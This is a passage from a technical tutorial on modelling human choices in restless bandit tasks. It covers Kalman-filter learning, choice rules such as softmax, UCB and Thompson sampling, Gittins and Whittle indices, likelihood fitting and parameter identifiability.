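The variance cannot grow for ever, because the pull towards 50 removes more of it as it gets larger. The two effects balance at σd²/(1 − λ²), or about 241, which is also the long-run variance of the machines' means. At that point, the player has lost all the information from past payoffs and knows only what anyone who understood the game would know about a machine they had never tried. Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, describes a neglected option as gradually turning back into a new one. With a plain random walk, the variance has no limit, and the gain for a neglected option gradually rises towards 1.

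The delta rule that Tuzsus and colleagues compare with the filter does not account for the time a player spends away from a machine. If the player returns after ten steps and gets a payoff of 50, a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.49 lowers the estimate from 70 to 60, while the filter lowers it to 53. A player following the delta rule may well choose the machine again when a player following the filter would not.

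Most choices in a bandit task do little to distinguish a Kalman filter from a delta rule. People tend to stay with a good machine for a while, and during such a run a delta rule with the right learning rate gives almost the same estimates for that machine as the filter. The first few visits to each machine and returns after a long absence provide most of the evidence that could separate the two models. Regular but infrequent visits can also help. If a player checks a machine on every fourth trial, the filter's gain for it settles at 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a machine played all the time, and a delta rule with a single learning rate cannot match both.

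A player could match the filter by counting visits if each option's mean reward were fixed. When the means drift, the player could still get close to the filter without calculating any variances, by remembering roughly how long ago each visit was.

### Rewards that are all or nothing

In many restless bandit tasks, an option gives either one point or nothing, and the probability of winning drifts. Researchers often apply the same filter to these tasks, treating a win as a reward of 1 and a loss as a reward of 0, although such rewards are far from normally distributed. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* defends using the filter with other kinds of reward, arguing that it is the optimal linear estimator for normal noise but can still be used in other cases.

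Win-or-lose rewards pose a difficulty because their noise depends on their mean. If an option wins with probability p, the variance of its rewards is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an option that wins half the time and 0.09 for one that wins 90 per cent of the time. A filter with a constant σo² is therefore bound to be wrong about the noise of some options. Piray and Daw point out that an experimenter also cannot make such rewards noisier without changing how good the option is.

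If the win probabilities are fixed, a player who starts out thinking that every win rate is equally likely can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Averbeck gives the resulting estimate after c choices and w wins as (w + 1)/(c + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record. The nth outcome moves this estimate by 1/(n + 2) of the prediction error, so the learning rate starts at 1/3 and then falls to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) proves that, in one task, an exact Bayesian learner and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a suitable changing learning rate make identical decisions after every possible history.

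The mean tracker can produce exactly the same learning rates. If v is set to 1/12, the variance of the player's starting belief, and σo² to 1/6, the average of p(1 − p) over all possible win rates, the gains are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The estimates are then exactly right, but the belief variances are not. After ten outcomes, the tracker always gives a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, while the correct figure ranges from 8 to 14 depending on the number of wins. This error doesn't affect a model that uses only the estimates, but a model in which uncertainty also affects choice would overstate the player's uncertainty about very good and very bad options and understate it for middling ones.

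When the win rates drift, there is no such simple solution, and the filter's settings need more care. In *Beyond reward learning deficits*, Chen, Knep and colleagues (2025) had 143 people, about half with early psychosis, choose among three images that gave one point or nothing. On each trial, each image's win rate had a 10 per cent chance of moving up or down by 0.1. In their filter, σo² is 0.25, σd² is 0.1, λ is 0.99 and θ is 0.5.

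The model's observation noise is right for an option that wins half the time, but its diffusion variance of 0.1 is far too large for the task. A step of 0.1 happens on one trial in ten, so the variance of the steps is 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001, a hundredth of the model's value. The gain for an option chosen on every trial settles at 0.46 with the model's variance, but would settle at about 0.05 with a variance of 0.001.

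The belief variances are also impossibly large for beliefs about a probability. Such a belief can have a variance of at most 0.25, which occurs when someone is sure that an option either always wins or never wins and thinks both equally likely. In this model, the variance passes 0.3 as soon as the player skips an option for one trial, and it approaches 5 if the player never chooses that option again. The order of the variances is still sensible, because options that have been neglected for longer have higher variances. Players may also assume that the win rates change much faster than they do. But the size of the variance no longer has its usual meaning, and neither does the size of any parameter that multiplies it.

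A more principled approach keeps the random walk but changes its scale. In the version of their model for binary outcomes, Piray and Daw let a hidden value x wander without limits and convert it into a win rate with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps the rate between 0 and 100 per cent. A step in x from 0 to 1 raises the win rate from 50 to 73 per cent, while a step from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95 to 98 per cent. However, the outcomes are no longer measurements of x with normally distributed noise, so Bayes' rule no longer turns one bell curve into another, and the updating rule has to be an approximation.

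Win rates may also jump instead of drifting. In the dynamic belief model, which *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* applies to a restless bandit, an option's win rate stays the same from one trial to the next with a certain probability and otherwise changes without warning. An exact learner would have to consider every possible time of the last change. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* also gives a simple approximation, which in the notation of the Kalman filter is

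new m = λ[m + k(r − m)] + (1 − λ)θ.

Here λ is the probability that nothing has changed, θ is the initial estimate of the win rate, and k is a constant. This update is the same as the one for a chosen option in a decaying random walk once the gain has settled. A player who expects occasional sudden jumps and one who expects a slow drift back to the average can therefore form nearly the same estimates from the same wins and losses.

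## Turning beliefs into choices

To predict what a player does next, the analyst needs a rule that turns the player's beliefs into a probability of choosing each option. Some rules use only the belief means, m, so uncertainty affects choices only through the learning rate. Others also use the belief variances, v, so a player may choose an option partly because they know little about it. In the formulas below, v is the variance just before the choice, after the latest diffusion step.

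### Rules that use only the means

A player who always picked the machine with the highest belief mean could abandon the best one after an unlucky payoff and never find out. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε the player picks any of the n machines at random, and otherwise picks the one with the highest mean:

P(best) = 1 − ε + ε/n

P(any other) = ε/n.

Under an ε-greedy rule with four machines and ε = 0.1, the player chooses the machine with the highest estimated mean 92.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time. If the highest estimated mean is 60, the player chooses a machine estimated at 59 just as often as one estimated at 20.

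Softmax makes the probability depend on how good each machine looks:

P(i) = exp(βmᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βmⱼ).

The inverse temperature, β, sets how closely choices follow the means. If β is 0, all choices are equally likely, and as β grows, the player comes closer to always picking the machine with the highest mean. With β = 0.2, each 5-point lead in the mean multiplies the odds of choosing one machine over another by 2.7. The player chooses a machine with a mean of 59 about four-fifths as often as one with a mean of 60, and almost never chooses one with a mean of 20.

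Softmax applies the same amount of randomness whether the player knows little or a lot about the options. When a player chooses the option with the lower estimated mean, they may be trying to learn about it, they may have made a mistake, or the analyst's estimate of their beliefs may be wrong. Softmax uses a single parameter, β, to account for all three possibilities.

### Rules that use the uncertainty

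One way to bring in uncertainty is to add a bonus to the value of poorly known options:

uᵢ = mᵢ + φ√vᵢ.

The exploration bonus, φ, is the number of points of mean reward that the player would give up for one extra point of belief standard deviation. In computer science, a player who always picks the highest u follows an upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, because u is the top of a range of plausible values for the mean. Speekenbrink points out that this rule is deterministic and so needs some added noise before it can describe people. The most popular solution puts u into softmax in place of m:

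P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ).

If φ is 0, the choice rule is ordinary softmax, and if φ is negative, the player avoids uncertain options. The value of φ depends on the scale on which the analyst measures uncertainty.

Thompson sampling has no bonus. The player draws one random value from the belief about each machine and picks the machine with the highest draw. A machine wins the draw with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the player's beliefs. For two machines with independent beliefs, this is

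P(1) = Φ[(m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (and has nothing to do with the bonus φ). With more machines there is no such simple formula, and the analyst calculates the probability numerically. The rule adds no parameters of its own, because the beliefs already determine how random the choices are.

Many models also include perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever it paid. The usual method gives the option chosen on the previous trial an extra value of ρ points:

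P(i) ∝ exp(β[mᵢ + φ√vᵢ + ρcᵢ]),

where cᵢ is 1 for that option and 0 for the others. Some analysts put ρ outside the brackets, which changes its units. The term matters for measuring φ. The player has just seen a payoff from the last machine, so it is usually the one they are least uncertain about. If the model has no ρ, a simple habit of repeating choices can look like a dislike of uncertainty.

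### One pair of beliefs under each rule

Suppose a person's belief about the first of two machines has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, and their belief about the second has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 9. The next table gives the probability of choosing the first machine when β = 0.2, first with these standard deviations and then with both doubled.

| Rule | Standard deviations 3 and 9 | Standard deviations 6 and 18 |
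|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Softmax | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Softmax with a bonus, φ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The bonus changes the values from 60 and 55 to 63 and 64, so the player slightly prefers the second machine. Doubling the standard deviations changes the values to 66 and 73, which makes the preference strong. Under Thompson sampling, the same doubling makes the draws more scattered, so the player chooses the first machine less often despite its 5-point lead. If the standard deviations kept growing in the same proportion, the probability of choosing the first machine would approach 0 with the bonus and one half with Thompson sampling.

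The bonus depends on the difference between the two standard deviations, while Thompson sampling depends on the total uncertainty. If both standard deviations are 9, the bonuses cancel and the probability is 0.73 again, as in ordinary softmax. Thompson sampling gives 0.65.

Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, which means choosing an option because it is uncertain, from random exploration, which means choosing with more randomness. Thompson sampling is a form of random exploration that increases with uncertainty, and experimenters can use the contrast in the table to test which kind people use. The distinction is less clear with more than two machines, because Thompson sampling can choose an uncertain machine most often even when that machine has the lowest mean. For example, if a player is almost certain that three machines are each worth 60, and believes that a fourth is worth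 55 with a standard deviation of 9, Thompson sampling picks the fourth about 29 per cent of the time and each of the others about 24 per cent.

### What the best possible player would do

None of these rules comes from working out how to earn the most points. To do that, the player has to value information, and its value depends on how long it will be useful. The standard approach discounts future rewards by a factor γ per trial. If γ is 0.95, a point on the next trial is worth 0.95 points now, and a point on every trial from now on is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 20 points.

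John Gittins and David Jones found the solution in the 1970s for machines that change only when someone plays them. It rests on a thought experiment with a single machine. On each trial the player can play the machine or retire on a fixed salary of G points per trial, for ever. A high salary makes it best to retire at once, and a low one makes it worth playing for a while. The Gittins index is the salary at which the player is indifferent. In symbols, it is the smallest G for which

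G/(1 − γ) = max E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ + γ^τ G/(1 − γ)],

where τ is the number of plays before retirement and the maximum is over all possible plans for when to retire.

The calculation is easy if the machine has a fixed mean and no noise, so that one payoff reveals the mean. The player tries the machine once, stays if its mean is above G, and otherwise retires. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, uses this case as an upper limit for noisy machines. The condition for indifference is

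G − m = γ/(1 − γ) × E[max(μ − G, 0)].

For the machine with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 9, and γ = 0.95, the solution is G = 65.4. Trying the machine once yields 10.4 points less on average than the salary. The machine has a 12 per cent chance of beating the salary, by 4.5 points on average when it does, and the later trials are together worth 19 trials now. The expected gain from later trials is therefore also 10.4 points. The machine with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3 has a lower index, 63.5, so the less familiar machine is the best choice.

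Gittins and Jones proved that a player with several independent machines earns the most by always playing the one with the highest index. The player can work out each machine's index without considering the others. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the principle as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

In their example, a player has an open box with a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open each further box, but can keep only one prize. Box A contains 14 with probability one half, box B contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If the player could open only one more box, A would be better, with an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6 for B. A rule that looks only one step ahead therefore opens A first. The index for a box is the size of the prize in hand at which opening the box would bring no expected gain. It is 12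 for A and 13 for B, so the index puts B first. Opening B first, and A only if B is empty, gives 11.4 on average, while the opposite order gives 11.3.

The index of a machine with normal payoffs is its belief mean plus a bonus, as in the UCB rule, but the bonus also depends on the noise. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* (Yao, 2006) reprints values that Gittins calculated. Those values and the noiseless case give the following bonuses for fixed means and γ = 0.95.

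| Observation noise variance as a multiple of belief variance | Bonus in belief standard deviations | Bonus for a standard deviation of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

A UCB rule gives the same bonus in all four rows. If single payoffs have a standard deviation of 90 points, the less familiar machine has an index of 57.2, and the player should choose the machine with the mean of 60. The player is just as uncertain as before, but reducing that uncertainty would now take too many payoffs to be worthwhile.

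Yao also proves that if the noise stays the same, the bonus per standard deviation never falls as belief variance rises. A constant φ therefore tends to overweight small uncertainties relative to large ones. The UCB rule is closer to the optimum for very patient players. Russo proves that as γ approaches 1, the Gittins bonus approaches a number of belief standard deviations that depends only on γ. But it converges slowly. At γ = 0.99, Russo's limiting formula gives 2.3 standard deviations, while the exact figure without noise is 1.7, and noise can only lower it.

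Most psychology experiments don't meet the conditions of Gittins's theorem. They have a fixed number of trials instead of steady discounting, so information loses value towards the end and is worthless on the last trial. Yao notes that such problems have no general closed-form solution. With two equally noisy machines and steady discounting, it is best to begin with a machine with both the higher mean and the higher variance. Yao only conjectures that this also holds for a fixed number of trials.

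### When the machines change on their own

A restless bandit breaks a more basic condition, that a machine stays as it was while nobody plays it. When that condition holds, the player can put a machine aside and come back to the same choice later. If the machine drifts, the player's belief about it changes in the meantime, so the best time to check it depends on when they plan to check the others. With four machines, the player has to plan for four means and four variances at once.

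*Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (Dance and Silander, 2017) cites proofs that restless bandits are in general PSPACE-hard, even to solve approximately. This means they are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. These proofs concern the worst cases, and some restless bandits are much easier. Piray numerically solves the case of two drifting machines, where the player needs to track only the two variances and the difference between the means.

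For larger problems, Peter Whittle proposed an index in 1988 that allows for machines that change while they are not being played. Instead of retiring for good, the player can rest a machine for one trial in return for a subsidy. The machine drifts while it rests, and the player can return to it at any time. The Whittle index is the subsidy that makes resting and playing equally attractive. The index makes sense only if raising the subsidy never turns resting into the worse choice, a property called indexability. Playing the machines with the highest indices is nearly optimal under certain conditions when there are very many machines and the player can play a fixed share of them at once. There is no such guarantee when the player chooses one machine out of four.

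*When are Kalman-Filter Restless Bandits Indexable?* (Dance and Silander, 2015) gave what appears to be the first proof of indexability for a simple Kalman filter. Dance and Silander's 2017 work, however, aims to keep uncertainty low, as in deciding which streets to watch with a few parking cameras, so high rewards do not count. Kuhn, Mandjes and Nazarathy (2015), in *Exploration vs Exploitation with Partially Observable Gaussian Autoregressive Arms*, studied a problem much closer to the four-machine task, in which rewards drift, return towards a central value, and are visible only when someone plays. They knew of no optimal rule and no closed formula for the Whittle index, and they assumed indexability because their numerical tests supported it.

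### Drift and noise have opposite effects on exploration

Piray's work from May 2026 asks how drift and noise should affect the value of exploring. It applies the retirement problem to a machine that follows a plain random walk. The index is again the belief mean plus a bonus, and Piray proves that, for a given belief variance after the last payoff, the bonus

- never falls as the diffusion variance, σd², rises;
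- never rises as the observation noise, σo², rises.

The proof for noise extends an argument of Yao's. It compares two players at machines whose hidden means are always identical, but one machine has noisier payoffs. The player at the less noisy machine can add a random number to each payoff before looking at it, and then has the same information as the other player. The added numbers average zero, so by copying the other player's plan for when to retire, this player earns the same on average. The less noisy machine is therefore worth at least as much.

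The proof for drift relies on the player being free to retire. The player can stay and benefit if the next payoff raises the estimate, or retire if it lowers the estimate. A wider spread of possible new estimates therefore makes the machine more valuable. The standard deviation of the next change in the estimate is v/√(v + σo²). With a belief variance v of 81, this is 8.2 points if the payoff standard deviation σo is 4 points, but only 2.0 points if σo is 40. Drift raises v before every payoff, so each payoff can change the estimate more and the player always has more to learn.

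UCB and Thompson sampling depend only on a belief's mean and total uncertainty. If the beliefs about two machines have the same mean and variance, these rules treat the machines alike, even if one machine's next payoff would be informative and the other's would reveal almost nothing.

Piray also gives a formula, called CAUSE, that approximates the best choice in a restless bandit. The derivation assumes that future rewards will turn out well and uses Bayes' rule to ask what the machine's mean must then be. The answer is higher than m, and part of the difference serves as the bonus. In the notation used here, with v again taken just before the choice,

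index = m + ½vS / √(1 + (π/8)vS²)

S = 2 / [(ln D + 1 − γ)(1 + √(1 + (π/8)σo²))]

D = ½[1 + √(1 + (π/8)σd²a²)],

where a is the value of S without drift (D = 1). For a very uncertain machine, the bonus is about 0.8 belief standard deviations, as in a UCB rule with φ = 0.8. For a well-known machine, it is roughly proportional to the belief variance and is smaller if the payoffs are noisy.

Piray tested the rules in simulations with four machines, 200 trials and γ = 0.95. All the simulated players used a Kalman filter with the correct variances. In the mixed condition, the machines differed moderately in both drift and noise. In the noise condition, payoffs scattered by 3 points on two machines and by 30 on the other two. In the drift condition, two machines had steps of 1 point and the other two had steps of 10. Each result is the discounted points a player lost compared with one who knew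 the true means.

| Rule | Mixed | Noise differs | Drift differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest mean | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| UCB, φ = 2 | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| UCB, φ = 1 | 41.4 | 82.2 | 104.7 |
| Gittins index for each machine | 42.6 | 74.1 | 125.0 |
| Whittle index | 39.3 | 74.7 | 107.1 |
| CAUSE | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

When the noise differed between machines, Thompson sampling and UCB with φ = 2 did worse than a strategy that never deliberately explored. They kept returning to the noisy machines, where uncertainty was high but hard to reduce. When the drift differed between machines, the strategy without deliberate exploration was by far the worst. In six problems with two machines, CAUSE's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the exact optimum.

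The comparison depends heavily on φ. With φ = 1, UCB was statistically tied with CAUSE in the mixed and drift conditions and fell behind only in the noise condition, where it did worse at every value of φ that Piray tried. In the four-machine task of Daw and colleagues, all machines have the same drift and noise, so a UCB player with a suitable φ would probably lose little.

### What the theorems leave out

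The theorems hold the belief variance fixed, but noise also makes players less certain about the machines they play. For a machine chosen on every trial, with γ = 0.95 and steps of 2.8 points, doubling the scatter of its payoffs from 4 to 8 points would lower the CAUSE bonus from 1.6 to 1.3 points if the belief variance stayed the same. But the belief variance settles higher when payoffs are noisier, which raises the bonus to 2.0 points. Ten trials after the player last chose the machine, the bonuses are nearly equal, at 5.9 points for the less noisy machine and 5.8 for the noisier one. An experimenter who adds noise to a machine and lets people play freely therefore can't assume that the best player would explore it less.

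The theorems also concern the retirement index, and choosing the option with the highest index is no longer optimal in a restless bandit. They assume a plain random walk, in which what the player learns stays useful because the current mean is always the best forecast of later means. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example in which information becomes useless almost at once. A player earns a dollar for each head and can toss either a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time or a second coin that lands always heads or always tails. On each trial there is a 99 per cent chance that someone replaces the second coin with a new one, equally likely to be either kind. If nobody ever replaced it, a player with several hundred tosses left should try it once. With replacement this frequent, trying it is pointless, so faster change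 has made exploration less valuable. Thompson sampling still picks the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents per toss on average, while always tossing the first coin would earn 99.

The four-machine task lies between these cases. Its means return towards 50, but slowly enough that information stays useful for dozens of trials, so Piray's result on drift probably holds there too, though the proof does not cover it. The index also loses its simple form when means return to a centre. Kuhn and colleagues calculated that the bonus then depends on the mean of the belief as well as its variance, and is largest for machines near the centre.

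The bonus in the CAUSE formula does not rise with drift when drift is small, although Piray describes it as rising with drift, like the Gittins bonus. With γ = 0.95, a noise variance of 16 and a belief variance of 9 after the last payoff, the bonus is 2.4 points without drift and only 1.5 points with a diffusion variance of 1. It does not return to 2.4 until the diffusion variance is above 20. Piray's comparison with the Gittins bonus covered diffusion variances from 10 to 1,000, at a different noise level. Changing the unit of reward also changes the size of the CAUSE bonus relative to the rewards, which would not happen with a true Gittins bonus. For the drift and noise of the four-machine task and a belief standard deviation of 9, the bonus is 5.7 points when rewards are counted in points, but equivalent to 4.2 points when they are counted in hundreds of points.

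The theorems assume that the player knows how much of the variation comes from drift and how much from noise. Piray simulated players who had to work this out from the payoffs. Those who could not adjust their estimate of the noise mistook noise for drift and explored the noisy machines 2.6 times as often as players who could estimate both. Piray knew of no experiment in people that had tested these predictions about exploration.

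## Fitting the model to choices and what the fit can identify

A choice rule gives the probability that a player with certain beliefs will pick each machine. An analyst with a record of someone's choices and payoffs has to infer the beliefs and the choice rule from that record. Some of these quantities clearly affect the choices, while others have no effect on them.

### From choices to a likelihood

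The analyst guesses a value for every parameter and runs the filter on the payoffs the person saw, in order. Before each trial, the filter gives a belief mean and variance for every machine, and the choice rule converts these into choice probabilities. The analyst records the probability given to the machine the person chose, then updates the filter with that machine's payoff. The model therefore predicts each choice from the person's own earlier choices and payoffs, not from simulated ones.

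The product of all these probabilities is the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole sequence of choices under the guessed parameters. Suppose a player with two machines chooses A, A, B and A, and the first three payoffs are 70, 60 and 40. The filter has the settings of the four-machine task, each belief starts at 50 with a variance of 100, and the choice rule is softmax. The last three columns give the probability of each choice for three values of β.

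| Choice | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | β = 0.02 | β = 0.06 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 67.0 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| B | 62.8 | 50.0 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| A | 62.6 | 41.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Product | | | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.034 |

With β at 0.2, the model predicts the second and fourth choices almost perfectly but gives the switch to B a probability of only 7 per cent. The best-fitting value of β is about 0.06. If the player had always chosen A and A's estimated value had stayed higher than B's, the likelihood would have kept rising with β, so there would be no best value. Short records often produce extreme estimates of β for this reason.

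Over hundreds of trials, the product of the choice probabilities becomes tiny. For the 4,161 choices of the fourteen people in the study of Daw and colleagues, it was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁵ under softmax, far below the smallest number that a computer normally stores. Analysts therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities. The total in that study was −3,972, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.38 per choice, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four machines. The Speekenbrink Lab tutorial *Modeling reinforcement learning (Part II)* (2019) works through the same steps with data from a restless bandit experiment.

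### Searching for the best values

An analyst fitting one parameter could try every value, but with six or seven, a program starts from a guess and keeps adjusting the parameters to raise the likelihood until no small change helps. A very different set of values may still give a higher likelihood.

Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for a family of delta-rule models in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*. If the estimates were known, the softmax likelihood would have a single peak. But the estimates depend on the learning rate, and the weight of an old payoff depends on a high power of 1 − α, so the fitting problem is not convex. A search that only goes uphill may therefore miss the best solution, and in the worst case the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Zhu and colleagues restore the single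 peak by letting the weights of past payoffs decline with age in any pattern. In a Kalman filter, the estimates depend on the variances in an even more complicated way. The usual precaution is to start the search from many different points, as Daw and colleagues did.

If the analyst fixes all the filter's settings in advance, the belief means and variances are known on every trial. Softmax with a bonus and perseveration then becomes an ordinary logistic regression with weights β, βφ and βρ, so its log-likelihood has no false peaks.

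The analyst still has to divide the second weight by the first to get φ, which can become very large when β is close to zero. For example, *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports a fit to a simple program that picked one of two machines at random on 90 per cent of trials and otherwise took the one with the higher average. The estimates were 0.012 for β and 27 for φ. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the program would give up 27 points of mean reward for one extra point of belief standard deviation, although its rule contains no term for uncertainty.

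### One person at a time or everyone together

An individual fit uses only one person's choices, so parameters can differ between people, but a few hundred choices may not be enough to determine many parameters. When Daw and colleagues fitted all the parameters separately for each person, many estimates were extreme.

A pooled fit finds one set of parameter values for the whole group. This gives steadier estimates but leaves out real differences between people. As a compromise, the main analysis in the 2006 study fitted a separate β for each person and one shared set of values for the other parameters.

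A hierarchical Bayesian fit lies between the two. Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) used one in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, for 31 men who each played the four-machine task three times, once on a placebo and once on each of two drugs. They assumed that the men's values of φ, for example, came from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. The fit estimates that mean and standard deviation together with each man's φ, and gives a range of plausible values for each instead of a single best one. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* (2026) takes the same hierarchical approach.

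The fit pulls each person's estimate towards the group mean, more strongly when their choices provide less information. Much like a Kalman update, it weights the two sources by their precision. If someone's own choices suggest a φ of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and the group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights are equal and the estimate is about 1.5. With a standard error of 1, it would be 1.2. A person whose choices provide little information therefore ends up looking average. Chakroun and colleagues gave each drug condition its own group distribution, so this pull did not bring the estimates for the three conditions closer together.

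### Comparing models

According to *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, model comparison is especially useful when models make similar qualitative predictions but differ quantitatively. The Kalman filter and the delta rule differ in this way. The likelihood alone isn't enough to choose between models, because adding a parameter never lowers the best likelihood and usually raises it a little, even if the parameter only captures noise.

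The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, penalizes a model for each parameter, and the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. Leave-one-out comparison refits the model without one piece of the data, scores its prediction of the missing piece, and repeats this for every piece.

In the 2006 study, the BIC penalty was about 4 log-likelihood units per parameter. Adding an exploration bonus to softmax left the log-likelihood unchanged at −3,972.1, so the simpler model scored better by the size of the penalty.

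The result of a leave-one-out comparison can depend on what is left out each time. Chakroun and colleagues left out all of one man's choices in one drug condition, which tests how well a model predicts a whole session. Leaving out single choices would test how well it predicts a choice after being fitted to the rest of the session. They approximated the result by reweighting a single fit of each model instead of refitting it 93 times. The best of their eight models combined the Kalman filter with a bonus and perseveration. Adding a term that made choices depend on total uncertainty lowered the score per choice from −0.5983 to −0.5999, or from a typical probability of 0.550 to 0.549. Over some 27,900 trials, this difference adds up to about 44 log-likelihood units.

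### A constant factor that leaves no trace

Even unlimited data would not reveal all the parameters of the usual models. Speekenbrink's proof, from 2019, takes a few lines. Multiply the initial belief variance, the observation noise variance and the diffusion variance by the same positive number c. The gain for the first reward is

cv / (cv + cσo²) = v / (v + σo²),

which is the same as before. The variance after the reward is (1 − k)cv, which is c times its old value. Speekenbrink uses a plain random walk, but the pull towards a centre makes no difference, since the diffusion step gives

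λ²(1 − k)cv + cσd² = c[λ²(1 − k)v + σd²].

The variance before the second reward is therefore also c times its old value, so the second gain is unchanged too, and the same holds on every later trial. With the same gains, the estimates are also the same. Softmax uses only the estimates, so the choice probabilities are identical, and no record of choices could be used to distinguish the two sets of variances. The fit can identify only the ratios between the variances.

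With a bonus, belief variance does affect choice, but adjusting φ can offset the change. Belief standard deviations grow by a factor of √c, so dividing φ by √c leaves every bonus unchanged. The next table shows this for c = 4, with a player who has had payoffs of 70 and then 60 from one machine.

| | Original settings | All variances times 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation noise, σo | 4 | 8 |
| Diffusion, σd | 2.8 | 5.6 |
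| Initial belief standard deviation | 10 | 20 |
| Gain for the first payoff | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gain for the second payoff | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Estimate before the third choice | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Belief standard deviation before the third choice | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| φ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bonus in points | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Speekenbrink's remedy is to fix one of the variances at any nonzero value, after which the data can in principle determine the rest. Many analysts had already done this. Daw and colleagues, for example, held σo at 4. But Speekenbrink points out that nobody had clearly explained why it was necessary, and the reason matters when researchers compare people. Suppose two players both have a φ of 1, but the second thinks everything about the machines is twice as variable as the first does, with payoffs scattering by 8 points instead of 4. An analyst who sets σo to 4 for both will find a φ of 1 for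 the first player and 2 for the second. The second player will then appear more attracted to uncertainty, although the two players differ only in how uncertain they feel.

The same problem affects comparisons between papers. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reanalyses the placebo sessions from Chakroun and colleagues' experiment but sets the two noise variances to 4 and 2.8, which were the standard deviations in the original task. This makes the belief standard deviations about 1.7 times smaller. Its average φ for people, 0.88, would therefore be roughly 0.5 on the original scale.

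The appendix to that paper proves that softmax with a bonus and perseveration is identifiable. This does not conflict with Speekenbrink's result, because the proof takes the filter's output as given and covers only β, φ and ρ. It requires that the belief means, the belief standard deviations and the record of the last choice do not simply duplicate one another, and they would hardly ever do so in a game of 300 trials.

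### Whether Thompson sampling escapes

Speekenbrink also shows that a Kalman filter with Thompson sampling is fully identifiable. In the earlier example with two machines, multiplying the belief variances by 4 lowered the probability of choosing the first machine from 70 to 60 per cent. Thompson sampling has no free parameter that could cancel this change, so the absolute size of the belief variances can be inferred from how random the choices are.

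The argument depends on uncertainty being the only source of randomness in people's choices. People also press the wrong button or stop paying attention, and under a pure Thompson sampling model their mistakes would look like uncertainty. Whether the result still holds with an extra parameter for choice noise depends on how the noise enters the model.

One version puts a free weight, w, in front of the uncertainty term:

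P(1) = Φ[w(m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)].

Pure Thompson sampling has a w of 1. If all variances are multiplied by 4, doubling w restores the original 70 per cent, so the scale of the variances is again unidentifiable. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* uses this version, with w between 0 and 4 and a separate term for directed exploration, following a model that Gershman published in 2018. It sets the scale by assumption, fixing the initial belief variance at 100 and the noise variance at 10.

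In another version, the player chooses at random on a fixed share of trials and uses Thompson sampling on the rest. The scale is still identifiable, because a Thompson sampler almost never picks the worse machine when the other is far better. Mistakes on those trials therefore show how often the player chooses at random, and the closer decisions then determine the variances.

The noise could also be a constant variance, s², added to the belief variances:

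P(1) = Φ[(m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂ + s²)].

A change in s² can cancel a factor of 4 on the belief variances only if v₁ + v₂ is the same on every trial. The scale is therefore identifiable in theory, but the only evidence for it is how much more random the choices become as total uncertainty rises. If total uncertainty hardly varies during the game, the estimate will be poor.

### Identifiable in theory but not in practice

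Fixing one variance does not guarantee useful estimates of the others. Savi (2013), in *Accurately Explaining Exploratory Decisions in a Non-Stationary Bandit Problem*, tested whether the 2006 model's parameters could be recovered under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. Three parameters could not be recovered, and Savi concluded that the model has "serious identification problems". The factor c is unlikely to explain these failures, because Daw and colleagues had already fixed σo.

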